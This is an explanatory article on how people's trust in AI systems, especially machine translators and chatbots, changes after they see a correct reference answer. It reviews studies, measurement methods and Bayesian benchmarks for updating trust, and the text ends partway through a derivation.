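# How seeing the correct answer changes people's trust in an AI system

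## What trust in an AI system means and what a reference answer can show

Trust in an AI system is a person's attitude that the system will help them get what they want, even though they cannot be sure it will. Researchers in psychology, human–computer interaction and machine translation measure it by asking people how much they trust a system and by observing whether they use its output. Some experiments measure trust twice, first after a person reads the system's output and again after they see the correct answer. The change between the two measurements indicates how much people learn about a system from finding out whether it was right.

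The Spanish sentence *Había varias pantallas chicas* means "There were several small screens". In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), Xiao, Zhang and colleagues showed it to visitors at a language museum in Washington, along with the machine translation "There were several girls in glasses". *Chicas* can mean "small" or "girls", and the English contains no sign that the system chose the wrong meaning. Visitors had to pick the picture that matched the Spanish message. One picture showed a set of framed screens on a wall, and the other showed an audience watching a smiling girl in glasses.

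Suppose a reader with no Spanish believes the English sentence, picks the girl, and then sees a human translator's version. (The museum visitors learned only whether they had picked the right picture.) That moment is the reveal. The human translation is a reference answer, an answer that people accept as correct and can compare with the output. Several things about the reader may change at this point, and they need separate names:

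- Output trust is trust in this one sentence. The question behind it is whether this answer is right, and once the reader has understood the human translation there is little left to trust.
- System trust is trust in the translator that produced the sentence, including whatever it produces next. The question is whether to expect good work from it in general, and one bad sentence settles that only in part.
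- A belief report is a number from 0 to 100, the reader's estimate of the chance that the next answer will be correct. It overlaps with system trust, but a researcher can set it beside the system's actual accuracy, which nobody can do with a rating of 4 out of 5.
- Reliance is what the reader does with the output: pick the picture with the girl, forward the sentence to a friend, or go and find someone who speaks Spanish.

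Stated trust is what people report when asked, and it includes output trust, system trust and belief reports. Researchers measure reliance by observing what people do. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured both in the same 240 people. In every round, participants chose whether to answer a question themselves or let a simulated AI answer it. After seeing the correct answer, they estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time and rated the statement "I trust the system" from 1 to 5.

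The reason for separating reliance from trust goes back to Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in Automation*, which is the starting point for much of the later work. The review covers autopilots and industrial controllers. In its account, a person's beliefs about a machine shape their trust, which is an attitude. That attitude leads to an intention, which becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it, because circumstances often prevent people from acting on their trust. An operator may trust an automated controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on isn't worth the effort.

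A person may also have little trust in a system and still have to use it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) offers a small piece of evidence from interviews with students who trusted AI answers less than those of human experts but relied on the AI more, apparently because they found it socially harder to approach an expert. Measuring only their stated trust would have led to the wrong prediction about which they relied on more.

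### Calibration, overtrust and undertrust

People's trust in an AI system should match what the system can do, which for a system that answers questions mostly means how often it is right. This match is called calibration. Lee and See open with examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a malfunctioning navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

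Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities. Lee and See called trust that falls short of those capabilities "distrust". Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, prefer "undertrust", because being too cautious with a language model mostly means missing an opportunity. "Undertrust" is also clearer because it always refers to a mistake, while "distrust" can also describe a reasonable response to a bad system.

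If a system is right 60% of the time and users expect it to be right 85% of the time, they overtrust it by 25 percentage points. They expect 15 errors in a hundred answers and get 40. If they accept every answer, they accept all 40 errors, and without reference answers they may never find out. A user who expects the same system to be right 40% of the time undertrusts it by 20 points and will probably reject correct answers.

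Real people also trusted an AI too little in the experiment behind *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026). One kind of AI recommendation was right 80% of the time, but in a survey afterwards, two groups of participants put its accuracy at 62% and 58% on average. Another kind was right 73% of the time, and the same two groups put its accuracy at 71% and 65%. On average, participants therefore trusted the less accurate kind more.

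A single average can hide that sort of mistake, so Lee and See add two further properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity is how far it attaches to particular functions of a system instead of the whole. Specificity matters for the simulated AI that Biswas and colleagues built, whose accuracy they fixed at 30% for spotting grammatical errors, 60% for planning a trip and 90% for answering questions about pictures. Someone who expected 60% on every task would be right on average but wrong by 30 percentage points on two of the three.

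Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, so both terms apply case by case. Appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. This is a stricter standard than calibration. A user who knows that the system is right 60% of the time and accepts every answer has perfectly calibrated beliefs but over-relies on the system 40% of the time.

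### Why readers cannot check for themselves

Calibrating trust in machine translation is hard because readers mostly can't see which outputs are correct. Translation researchers separate fluency, how well formed a text is in the language the reader knows, from adequacy, how much of the original meaning it keeps. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) is an early pilot study in which readers rated machine translations before and after seeing a human one. It starts from the observation that people reading foreign news can judge fluency at once but typically have no idea about adequacy. They then judge accuracy by fluency because it is all they can see. The consequences can be serious. The paper cites the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in October 2017 because of an inaccurate Facebook translation.

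In the museum experiment, which errors the 452 visitors noticed depended on how much Spanish they knew. Highly proficient visitors noticed every type of error, while those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but missed errors of meaning. Those with no Spanish noticed neither, even though other English speakers had spotted the clumsy sentences without seeing the Spanish. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who didn't know the language over-relied on bad translations more because they had no way to check them and nothing else to use than because they were confident in them.

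Showing people the original text does not reliably lead them to rate a more complete version higher. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 306 people saw an English text beside an English version that had supposedly been translated into Chinese and back. Nearly all were native English speakers, so they could read both texts. Some saw an easy-reading version that dropped a good deal of content, and others saw a version in which a researcher had restored much of it. With simple stories, people rated the fuller version about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale. With passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, the difference was 0.02 points, although the fuller version shared 45% of its content words with the original and the easy version shared only 14%.

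Readers of the *Meditations* may have noticed the losses and forgiven them because the text was readable. A single rating of overall quality cannot separate losses from readability. The simple and difficult passages also differed in genre and length. Either way, the ratings for the difficult text did not show how much of it was preserved.

Clumsy prose is becoming a less reliable sign of a bad translation. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), 12 of 15 readers had expected the machine translation to be worse or easier to detect than it was. They still complained of choppy passages and run-on sentences, so some clumsiness remains in literary prose.

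People have the same difficulty judging a chatbot's answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all since superseded. Participants read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. On multiple-choice questions, their estimates were generally too high. The researchers also measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. Participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, scored 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations raised participants' confidence but did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

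How confident a newer model sounds is also a poor guide to its accuracy. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the confidence models assigned to their own answers was largely independent of whether the answers were correct. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user and as high as 60% when it came from the model.

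People also have trouble noticing when an AI's displayed confidence is wrong. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), participants identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. When its displayed confidence averaged 80%, only 26% of participants recognised that it was too high. When it averaged 60%, 29% recognised that it was too low. In a second experiment, about three quarters recognised the mismatch after the researchers told them whether each answer was correct. But the researchers also told them that the confidence was too high or too low, so it is hard to know how much knowing which answers were correct helped.

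### Where reference answers exist

A reference answer gives people something to compare an AI system's output with. It may be a human translation, the answer key to an exam or benchmark, or a diagnosis that a later biopsy confirms. Each comes from outside the system being judged, and people have accepted it as correct for reasons unrelated to how convincing the system's output was.

Unlike a reference answer, a citation is part of the AI system's output. The document it points to may not support the claim, or may not exist, and the reader has to try opening it to find out. Ryser and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people trusted answers with references more, even when the references were fabricated or irrelevant. Trust fell once people checked the references. But they also cite an international survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said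 they relied on AI output without verifying it. A citation can therefore raise trust without any change in accuracy, and a reference answer can show that this trust was misplaced.

How clearly a reference answer shows whether the AI is right depends on the task. For a multiple-choice question, the comparison is trivial. A short-answer trivia question takes some judgement because two phrasings can name the same thing, and Steyvers and colleagues had people decide whether each of the model's answers matched the reference. Translation takes more judgement because a sentence usually has several good translations. A difference from the human version is not in itself an error, so the reader has to work out whether the meaning has changed.

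For some tasks, researchers have to create the reference answer. Biswas and colleagues could take correct answers for grammar and for questions about pictures from existing benchmarks. But planning an ordinary holiday has no single correct answer, so they constructed the travel itineraries by hand so that each problem had exactly one verifiable solution.

Much of what people ask AI systems has no reference answer, such as whether to leave a job or how a condolence letter should read. If someone follows advice to change jobs and the new job goes badly, nobody can observe how the old one would have turned out. Evidence about how seeing the correct answer changes people's trust comes from tasks that have one, so applying it to advice or open-ended writing requires guesswork.

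People may learn very little from experience with an AI system if they never see the correct answer. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 128 students talked with assistants and received no feedback. The assistants' record in earlier conversations was helpful, mixed or unhelpful, but in the final conversations they were highly persuasive regardless of that record.

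The museum reader who has seen the human translation now knows that the AI translator got one sentence wrong, so output trust should drop close to the bottom of the scale. The reader has learned less about how accurate its next sentence will be. A reader who expected 85% accuracy already allowed for 15 errors in a hundred sentences, and this could be one of them. It could also be one of the 40 that a 60% accurate system would make. System trust and the belief report should therefore fall, but not to zero, and probability theory can specify how far, given how firmly the reader held the original 85% estimate. It is an open question whether people's trust changes by the right amount after they see the correct answer.

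## How trust is measured before and after the reveal

In a 2018 pilot by Martindale and Carpuat, people rated machine-translated news before and after the reveal. The pilot measured output trust and system trust separately, and its analysis included only 89 people's answers. Its main result was odd, because people who had just seen evidence that a translation was misleading trusted it, on average, no less than before.

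### The 2018 pilot, step by step

The survey company Qualtrics recruited adults in the United States. After some questions about their familiarity with translation, they read five machine translations, which the survey presented as the work of one system. In reality they came from systems entered in a 2016 translation competition. Each translation went through the same steps:

1. Participants read the machine translation on its own.
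2. They answered a comprehension question by choosing between two summaries with opposite meanings. They also rated their trust in this translation and their trust in the system, given everything they had seen from it so far.
3. The survey showed them a human translation of the same passage. This was the reveal.
4. They reported whether their judgement of the machine translation had changed, and how much they now trusted the system.

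Everyone saw the same good translations in first, second, third and fifth place. The fourth translation was of the same passage for everyone, but its quality differed by group. A control group of 29 people saw another good translation, 32 people saw a disfluent one in clumsy English, and 28 saw a misleading one, which read fairly smoothly but gave a different meaning from the human version. The disfluent translation had also lost a fair amount of the meaning, so comparing the two bad versions does not fully separate the effect of clumsy English from that of wrong meaning.

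People who read the misleading translation were counted as correct on the comprehension question if they chose the wrong meaning that the machine had produced. Martindale and Carpuat kept only those people, so everyone left in that group had taken in the wrong meaning before the reveal. They expected this group to lose more trust than people who had merely read bad English. This expectation came from a 2016 face-recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which an automated aid suggested which of two faces people had seen before. Trust dropped much further when people had accepted a wrong suggestion than when they had rejected one.

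In the pilot, no reveal changed output trust significantly, in any group or for any of the five translations. Trust in the misleading translation averaged 3.00 before the reveal and 3.11 after it. System trust fell by 0.21 points in the misleading group, not significantly different from the change in the control group. In the disfluent group, system trust fell from 3.50 after the third translation to 2.31 after the fourth, then returned to its earlier level as soon as people saw the good fifth translation.

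The fall from 3.50 to 2.31 is the pilot's clearest effect, but the reveal may have had little to do with it. The fall is measured from one translation to the next, so it includes any reaction to the clumsy English, which readers could see before they were shown a human version.

Trust in the system also dipped after the third translation in all three groups, although annotators had rated that translation as good. Participants seem to have found it confusing. Martindale and Carpuat set that translation aside when they concluded that good translations raise trust, which makes their conclusion weaker than it looks.

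### Why trust in the misleading translation did not fall

Many people may never have realised that the translation was wrong. Nobody checked whether they understood the human version, or whether they read it at all. Martindale and Carpuat suggest asking the comprehension question again after the reveal. Anyone who switches to the other summary has noticed the error, and it is their trust that ought to fall. (They would also be the more careful readers, so their reaction wouldn't necessarily hold for everyone else.)

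The result also rests on a single misleading passage. A thousand participants would give a very precise estimate of how readers react to that passage, but wouldn't show whether they react the same way to others. The museum experiment by Xiao and colleagues, which followed the pilot in 2025, used several kinds of error.

Participants in the pilot also had nothing to lose by believing a false news story. By contrast, in a 2003 route-planning experiment that Martindale and Carpuat describe, people bet credits on how good each route would be, and the credits affected their pay. The researchers' proposals for a follow-up include asking people whether they would post the machine translation on social media under their own name.

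The groups were also small enough to differ by chance. In the misleading group, 57% had a positive opinion of machine translation at the start, compared with 34% of the control group and 31% of the disfluent group. Measuring changes in trust instead of levels corrects for some of this imbalance, but people who already like machine translation may also forgive its errors more quickly.

Each of the 28 people in the misleading group had a score before and a score after, which calls for a paired test of whether the average change per person differs from zero. With 28 people, that test has 27 degrees of freedom. Martindale and Carpuat report 54, the number for two separate groups of 28, so they apparently treated the two sets of scores as if they came from different people. For the fall in the disfluent group's scores, they report 62, where a paired test on 32 people would have 31.

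Pairing matters because a person's two ratings usually resemble each other. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the ratings before and after, and $r$ is the correlation between them, then the standard deviation of the changes is

$$s_{\text{change}} = \sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\,r\,s_1 s_2}$$

An unpaired test ignores the correlation between participants' trust ratings before and after the reveal. With the pilot's standard deviations of 1.76 and 2.51, it gives a 95% confidence interval for the change from a fall of about 1.0 points to a rise of about 1.3, so the pilot could easily have missed a real drop. If the correlation were 0.7, which is a plausible guess, a paired test would narrow the interval to between a fall of 0.6 and a rise of 0.8.

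Pairing each person's before and after ratings would still not have supported the hypothesis. Even if the two sets of ratings were perfectly correlated, a change of 0.11 would be less than one standard error from zero. In the other before-and-after comparisons, the analysis could have missed a small change that most people shared. Checking this would require the individual ratings.

A paired test compares each person's ratings before and after, so differences between people cannot hide a change. This makes a finding of no change easier to interpret. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) used a paired test to compare people's trust in an AI system before and after a tutorial. Trust went from 2.996 to 3.016, which was not a significant change.

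In the pilot, the standard deviation of trust in the misleading translation grew from 1.76 to 2.51 after the reveal, while the average changed by only 0.11. Some people must therefore have reported trusting it more and others less. It is strange that anyone would trust a translation more after seeing that it was wrong, and the wording of the question may partly explain this.

### Asking for the change or for a new rating

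Martindale and Carpuat asked people how their judgement of the translation had changed and added the answer to the first rating, rather than asking for a second rating. Pollsters often ask questions like this, and *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) showed that the answers can be badly misleading. In one of its examples, a 2017 poll, 29% of Alabama voters said that allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a Senate candidate, made them more likely to support him. Graham and Coppock think most of them meant that they supported him anyway. People who want to say how they feel about something will do so even when the question asks how their feelings have changed.

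They tested this with a less well-known politician, a Minnesota state legislator whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. When asked how the accusation affected their vote, 87% of Democrats said it made them less likely to support him, while most Republicans said it made no difference. But asking people about the change identified the wrong group, as a comparison with people who read a description without the accusation showed. The accusation lowered support for him by about two points on a seven-point scale among Republicans and had no effect among Democrats, presumably because few Democrats would have voted for him anyway.

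Across 20 such comparisons, the change question got the direction of the effect wrong 12 times, a count that *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* does not change. Graham and Coppock's alternative, which asks people for their current attitude and then what they would have answered had they not known the information, was wrong 3 times. In a study of trust, the second question would be "How much would you trust this translation if you had never seen the human one?" This is a reasonable fallback for a researcher who has no first rating, but people still have to guess how they would have answered. Republicans in the Minnesota example underestimated the effect on their own support by almost a point.

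In the pilot, a reader who liked the system could have answered "more" to mean "I still trust it", and a sceptic could have answered "less" to mean "I never did". Such answers would leave the average about the same and widen the spread, as happened in the pilot. A real split of opinion over the human translation would have the same effect, so this explanation is only plausible. Participants had also rated their trust before the change question, which should make such answers less likely. When Graham and Coppock let people state their attitude first, the share reporting any change fell by about 10 percentage points.

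People are also poor at noticing that their answers have changed. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, asked Americans the same political questions twice within one survey and then asked whether their views had changed. About 30% of answers were different the second time. Of the people whose answers changed, 39% reported the change correctly, 50% reported no change, and 11% reported a change in the opposite direction. Some of the 50% may have been right, since people sometimes pick a neighbouring option without having changed their mind. Even so, asking people whether their trust has changed is a poor substitute for having them rate it before and after the reveal.

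Hindsight bias also distorts people's memory of how much they trusted the system. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to believe that they saw it coming. A reader who has just learned that *chicas* meant "small" may feel that the phrase "girls in glasses" always looked suspicious, and report no change in trust because they now remember having had doubts. Graham and Coppock cite several long-term studies in which people remembered their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they had been. Researchers can keep hindsight out of the first rating by collecting it before the reveal instead of asking people to recall it. Hindsight can still affect the second rating, because a reader to whom the mistake now seems obvious may judge the system more harshly for making it.

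Trust ratings from before and after a reveal are comparable only if people rate the same thing both times. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 people rated their trust in AI generally before the study and their trust in one particular chatbot after using it. The average rose from 3.57 to 3.85, and the researchers concluded that using the chatbot increased trust, but people could equally have trusted this chatbot more than AI in general from the start. A study of reveals can make the same mistake by asking about "machine translation" before the reveal and "this system" afterwards.

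### Ratings, percentages and bets

Most studies of trust use a Likert scale, on which people choose one of a few ordered options, such as from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). These scales are quick and familiar, but coarse. Someone whose confidence in a system falls from 85% to 80% will probably choose 4 both times. If a single error should change trust by only a few percentage points, a five-point scale will record no change for most people and a large change for the few near a boundary between two options.

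Translation researchers had a similar problem when they asked judges to score translations. According to Martindale and Carpuat, agreement between judges improved once researchers replaced a five-point scale with a 100-point one and expressed each score relative to that judge's own average and spread. Adjusting the scores this way corrects for some judges being harsher than others. In a study of trust, it would also remove each person's average level of trust, so researchers couldn't tell whether people trusted the system too much.

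In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), participants filled in several questionnaires about an advisor and rated the advisor's trustworthiness from 1 to 100. Unlike a belief report, this rating can't be compared with the advisor's actual accuracy, because a 70 isn't a prediction that the advisor will be right 70% of the time.

Likert questionnaires can measure feelings that a percentage leaves out, such as wariness of a system. Researchers usually average the items into one score, which assumes that they all measure the same thing. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski and Brühlmann, 2024) tested this assumption for the most widely used trust questionnaire by having 1,485 people rate trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. Their answers fitted two scales, one for trust and one for distrust, better than a single scale. An error could therefore make people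 more suspicious of a system without making them much less confident in it, and an average over all the items would not show which had changed.

Researchers can also measure trust with bets. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), participants saw a question, an AI's answer and the AI's displayed confidence. They decided whether the answer was correct and bet up to 10 cents on that decision. They then learned whether the AI had been right and how much they had won or lost. The researchers thought that just asking people how confident they were would be inadequate for paid online workers, who have little reason to think hard about their rating when no money depends on it.

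People can't bet on an answer once they know whether it was right, so when trust is measured by bets, the effect of a reveal only appears in the bet on the next answer. That bet is also influenced by the new question and the confidence displayed with the answer, and it takes many rounds to separate these influences from the effect of the reveal. The experiment collected about 18,000 rounds. Unlike reported beliefs, bets also depend on how much people like to gamble.

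### How often to ask

Most research on trust in AI doesn't measure how trust changes. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) examined the 128 most cited studies in the field and found that 88 of them had measured trust only once. A single rating at the end of the pilot would have missed the drop in the disfluent group's trust after the fourth translation, because trust had recovered by the fifth.

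Asking about trust after every item shows which items changed it, but it constantly interrupts people. The pilot had four trust questions about each translation, or 20 in all. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) instead gave people a slider that they could move whenever their trust in a robot changed. Afterwards, 85% of the reasons people gave for moving it were about how well the robot did its job, although nobody had defined trust for them. The researchers considered resetting the slider after each attempt, which would have produced more ratings but would also have made people think about trust when they otherwise wouldn't have.

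An untouched slider is ambiguous, because the person may have decided that their trust hadn't changed or may have forgotten that the slider was there. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes a robot study that asked trust questions at set points and also gave people buttons to press whenever their trust went up or down. The case for asking at set points is stronger for a reveal, because the researcher knows exactly when the person sees the correct answer.

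### The same people twice, or two separate groups

People differ a lot in how much they trust AI, which makes an effect harder to detect when comparing two groups. Comparing the same people before and after removes most of this variation. In *Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance* (2025), 45 participants rated their trust in an AI driving assistant before and after an experiment, and the average rose from 50.7 to 60.0 on a percentage scale. The two ratings correlated at 0.61, and the average change had a standard error of 1.8 points. With two separate groups and the same spread of ratings, it would take about 111 people in each group, or 222 in all, to reach the same precision.

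For a long time, survey researchers avoided asking people the same question twice because they feared that the first answer would distort the second. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston's *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (2021) compared asking once with asking twice in six studies. The results tended to be the same, but asking twice gave much better precision. Jordan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 13,163 people. They ran six experiments on political opinions in each of three samples and randomly assigned each person to answer once or twice. Asking twice cut the standard error roughly in half, but it also shrank the measured effects by about 20%.

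Some researchers go further and put each person through both conditions, one after the other. For the reveal, this would mean that half the participants get reference answers in the first half of the session and none in the second, while the other half do it the other way round. It looks efficient, but people can't unlearn what a reference answer has taught them about the system. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, worked out what such carryover does to the estimate. They write $\tau$ for the true average effect and $\delta$ for the carryover gap, which is the average carryover among people who had the control condition first minus the average among people who had the treatment first. Pooling both halves of the session then estimates

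$$\tau + \frac{\delta}{2}$$

Suppose that seeing reference answers lowers system trust by 10 points and that the drop lasts. People who start with reference answers carry the full drop into the second half, while those who start without them carry nothing. The difference in carryover is 0 − (−10) = 10, so the pooled estimate is −10 + 10/2 = −5, which is half the true effect. The two groups do not differ in the second half because everyone has seen reference answers by then.

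Researchers often run a statistical test for carryover and pool the data if they find none. Liu and Zhang show that this test usually has less statistical power than the test for the effect itself. When they subtracted 0.20 scale points from one group's second answers in real data from Clifford and colleagues to create carryover, the test failed to detect it. They still recommend the design when there is good reason to expect equal carryover in both orders. Carryover is likely to be unequal with reference answers, so it is safer to use only the first half of the session, or separate groups from the start.

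### What a control group can correct

In the pilot, even the control group saw a human translation after every passage. That group shows how trust changes after the reveal when the machine translation is good. But because nobody rated their trust twice without a reveal in between, the pilot can't show how much ratings drift when people are simply asked again.

A control group for the reveal would rate the machine translation, reread it for about as long as the other group spends reading the human reference translation, and rate it again. The effect of the reveal is the change in trust in the group that saw the reference minus the change in the control group. If trust falls from 80 to 68 with the reveal and from 80 to 77 without it, the reveal accounts for 9 of the 12 points.

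A comparison group that rates its trust twice without a reveal is especially useful for detecting regression to the mean. A rating reflects a person's attitude plus chance variation in mood or attention. Very high and very low ratings tend to be partly due to chance, so people who start very high tend to come down the second time and people who start very low tend to go up. Suppose that the average rating is 75 and the spread is the same both times, and that two ratings without a reveal correlate at 0.6. People who start at 95, which is 20 points above average, will average 87 the second time, which is 12 points above. People who start at 55 will average 63. A researcher who looked separately at people with high and low initial trust would see both groups move towards the middle and might conclude that the reveal had calibrated their trust, even though the same movement would have happened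 without it.

Regression to the mean doesn't bias the average over all participants, as long as nobody selected them for their first rating, but it can distort comparisons between subgroups. The driving study concluded from the correlation of 0.61 that people with higher initial trust were more likely to keep or increase it. But its own figures imply a correlation of about −0.24 between initial trust and the gain, so on average those who started higher gained less. Regression to the mean could produce that by itself. To separate it from an effect of the reveal, researchers can compare people with others who started at the same level but saw no reveal. Averaging several initial ratings from each person also helps, because random errors partly cancel out.

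The first rating can also change the second by making people think about something they would otherwise have ignored. In *From Perception to Action* (2026), a study of chatbot designs meant to save energy, participants rated their energy awareness every day, and the researchers warn that the question alone may have raised that awareness. Similarly, someone who has just rated a translation's trustworthiness may search the human version for differences. Ordinary readers don't do that, so the pilot may have overstated how much people notice.

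Rating trust before the reveal may change how people respond to it. A control group that also rates twice can't fully correct for this, because it never sees a reveal. Researchers can add two groups that rate only once, at the end, one with a reveal and one without. Psychologists call this the Solomon four-group design. The difference between the two added groups gives the effect of the reveal on people who made no first rating. If it matches the effect in the groups that rated twice, the first rating didn't change the effect of the reveal. The design needs many participants, because single ratings are much noisier than changes between two ratings by the same person, and the researcher is looking for a difference between two differences.

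### Distortions that remain

Someone who rates a system 5 out of 5 can't go higher after a success, and someone who reports a 95% chance of a correct answer can go up by only 5 points but down by 95. When people already trust a system, errors can therefore appear to matter more than successes simply because ratings have more room to fall than to rise. Researchers can report how many people started at the end of the scale, and choose a system that is right often enough to be believable but not so often that everyone starts at the top. This problem doesn't explain the pilot's result, because trust in the misleading translation started at 3.00 and had plenty of room to fall. System trust in the disfluent group, for example, dropped to 2.31.

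People who want to appear consistent keep their second rating closer to their first. This is probably part of the reason effects shrank by 20% when Jordan and colleagues asked people twice. The effects shrank by 54% among people who correctly said whether their answers had changed, and by about 2% among the others. The researchers treat this comparison with caution because people answered that question after seeing the information, which itself affected how many got it right.

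Putting other questions between the two ratings so that people forget the first doesn't work. When Jordan and colleagues varied the distance between the ratings, the effects became very slightly smaller as it grew. They tested this only within a single survey. A gap of days might work better, but revealing the answer days after the output would be a different experiment. Adding a group that rates only once is still the best way to find out how much is missing.

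The shrinkage matters more in larger studies, where random error is smaller. Suppose trust truly falls by 10 points but asking twice records a fall of 8. In a small study, the standard error might be 5 points when people are asked once and 2.5 when they are asked twice. The typical total error, which combines bias and standard error, is then 5 points for asking once and about 3.2 for asking twice, so asking twice is better despite the bias. With 25 times as many people, the standard errors fall to 1 and 0.5 and the typical total errors to 1 and about 2.1, so asking once is better.

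The shrinkage also affects comparisons with a Bayesian benchmark, the change in belief that probability theory prescribes. If people should lower their estimate by 10 points but report a drop of only 8, they seem to update slightly too little, though repeating the question could by itself have produced the gap. The 20% figure may not carry over exactly to trust in an AI system, since it comes from opinions on matters like foreign aid and drug imports. People may hold their trust in a translator they first used five minutes ago less firmly than those opinions, or they may remember their last rating better and stick to it.

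According to *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, an analysis of many experiments on risk, guessing what the experimenter wants tends to enlarge the differences between conditions when the same people go through both. The purpose of a before-and-after study is hard to disguise, because participants who rate their trust, see that the AI was wrong and then get the same question again can easily work out which answer would please the researcher.

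The most suspicious results come from *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026). After one guided session with a scam detector, with no control group, participants' trust in AI safety advice rose from 3.89 to 4.60 out of 5. No participant gave a lower rating than before on any of four measures. The system's developers say this uniformity fits a wish to please, a tendency to agree, or ratings clustered near the top of the scale better than it fits a real effect.

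There is good evidence that anonymous online participants don't change their answers much to suit researchers. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 2,252 participants, some of whom were told the hypothesis. One experiment was similar in form to a study of reveals, because it measured how far attitudes to a group changed on a 100-point scale. Telling people the hypothesis altered that change by less than half a point. Older experiments, mostly with students in laboratories, had found a small effect, and telling people that they would be doing the researchers a favour sometimes had a large one. A guided demonstration by the people who built the system is probably closer to that situation than to an anonymous survey.

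*Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) observes that studies with computers often don't control for demand characteristics, although several simple precautions exist. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) asks people at the end what they thought the study was about, so that the analysis can leave out those who guessed. Researchers can also repeat the comparison with separate groups. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, the same people said what they would pay for an AI subscription if 20% of other families used one and if 80% did, and the difference was about $11. The difference was $8.04 when each scenario had a separate group, so the original result was mostly real, though perhaps somewhat inflated.

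It also helps to mix correct and incorrect outputs in an order that participants can't predict. A participant who only wants to please the researcher then has to raise their reported trust after a correct output is revealed and lower it after an incorrect one, without knowing by how much. Researchers can therefore compare the size of each change with a benchmark to learn something that this participant couldn't have supplied by guessing the study's purpose.

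## How far trust should move once the correct answer is known

Probability theory gives one benchmark for trust in a single answer and another for trust in the system that produced it. Both start from what the person believed before seeing the correct answer, so they apply even if that belief was badly wrong.

### Belief in the single answer

With a multiple-choice question and a reliable answer key, a person's belief that the answer is right should simply go to 100% or 0%.

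How far trust in a translation should move after the reader sees a human version depends on how well the reader can tell a real error from a difference in wording. For example, a reader might expect 80% of a system's translations to be right, and think that 1% of the right ones and 99% of the wrong ones conflict with the human version. Out of 1,000 translations, 8 of the 800 right ones and 198 of the 200 wrong ones would then seem to conflict. A translation that seems to conflict would therefore have an 8 in 206 chance of being right, or about 4%.

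If the passage allows many good wordings, or the reader compares the two versions carelessly, 30% of right translations and 95% of wrong ones might seem to conflict with the correct version. The counts would then be 240 right and 190 wrong, so a translation that seems to conflict would still be more likely to be right than wrong (56%). Some people in the 2018 pilot may have compared the versions this carelessly, and for them a small drop in output trust would have been reasonable.

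### Belief in the system

For the system, each result is a single observation, and its effect depends on how firmly the person held their starting belief. Prior strength expresses this firmness as a number of past observations. A reader who gives the next translation an 80% chance of being right, with a prior strength of 10, should react to new evidence like someone who has seen ten translations, eight of them right. New results join the count. If the starting belief is $p$, the prior strength is $S$, and the person then sees $c$ correct and $f$ incorrect answers, the new belief should be

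$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{Sp + c}{S + c + f}$$

With a prior strength of 10, one error turns the reader's eight successes out of ten into eight out of eleven, so belief falls from 0.80 to 0.727. With a prior strength of 2, the same error lowers it to 1.6/3, or 0.533. Three errors in a row with a prior strength of 10 lower it to 8/13, or 0.615.

| Prior strength, starting from 0.80 | After one correct answer | After one error | After three errors |
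|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.533 | 0.320 |
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.727 | 0.615 |
| 50 | 0.804 | 0.784 | 0.755 |

The rule comes from treating the system's true accuracy, $\theta$, as unknown. The person spreads their belief over the possible values of $\theta$, in proportion to

$$\theta^{Sp-1}(1-\theta)^{S(1-p)-1}$$

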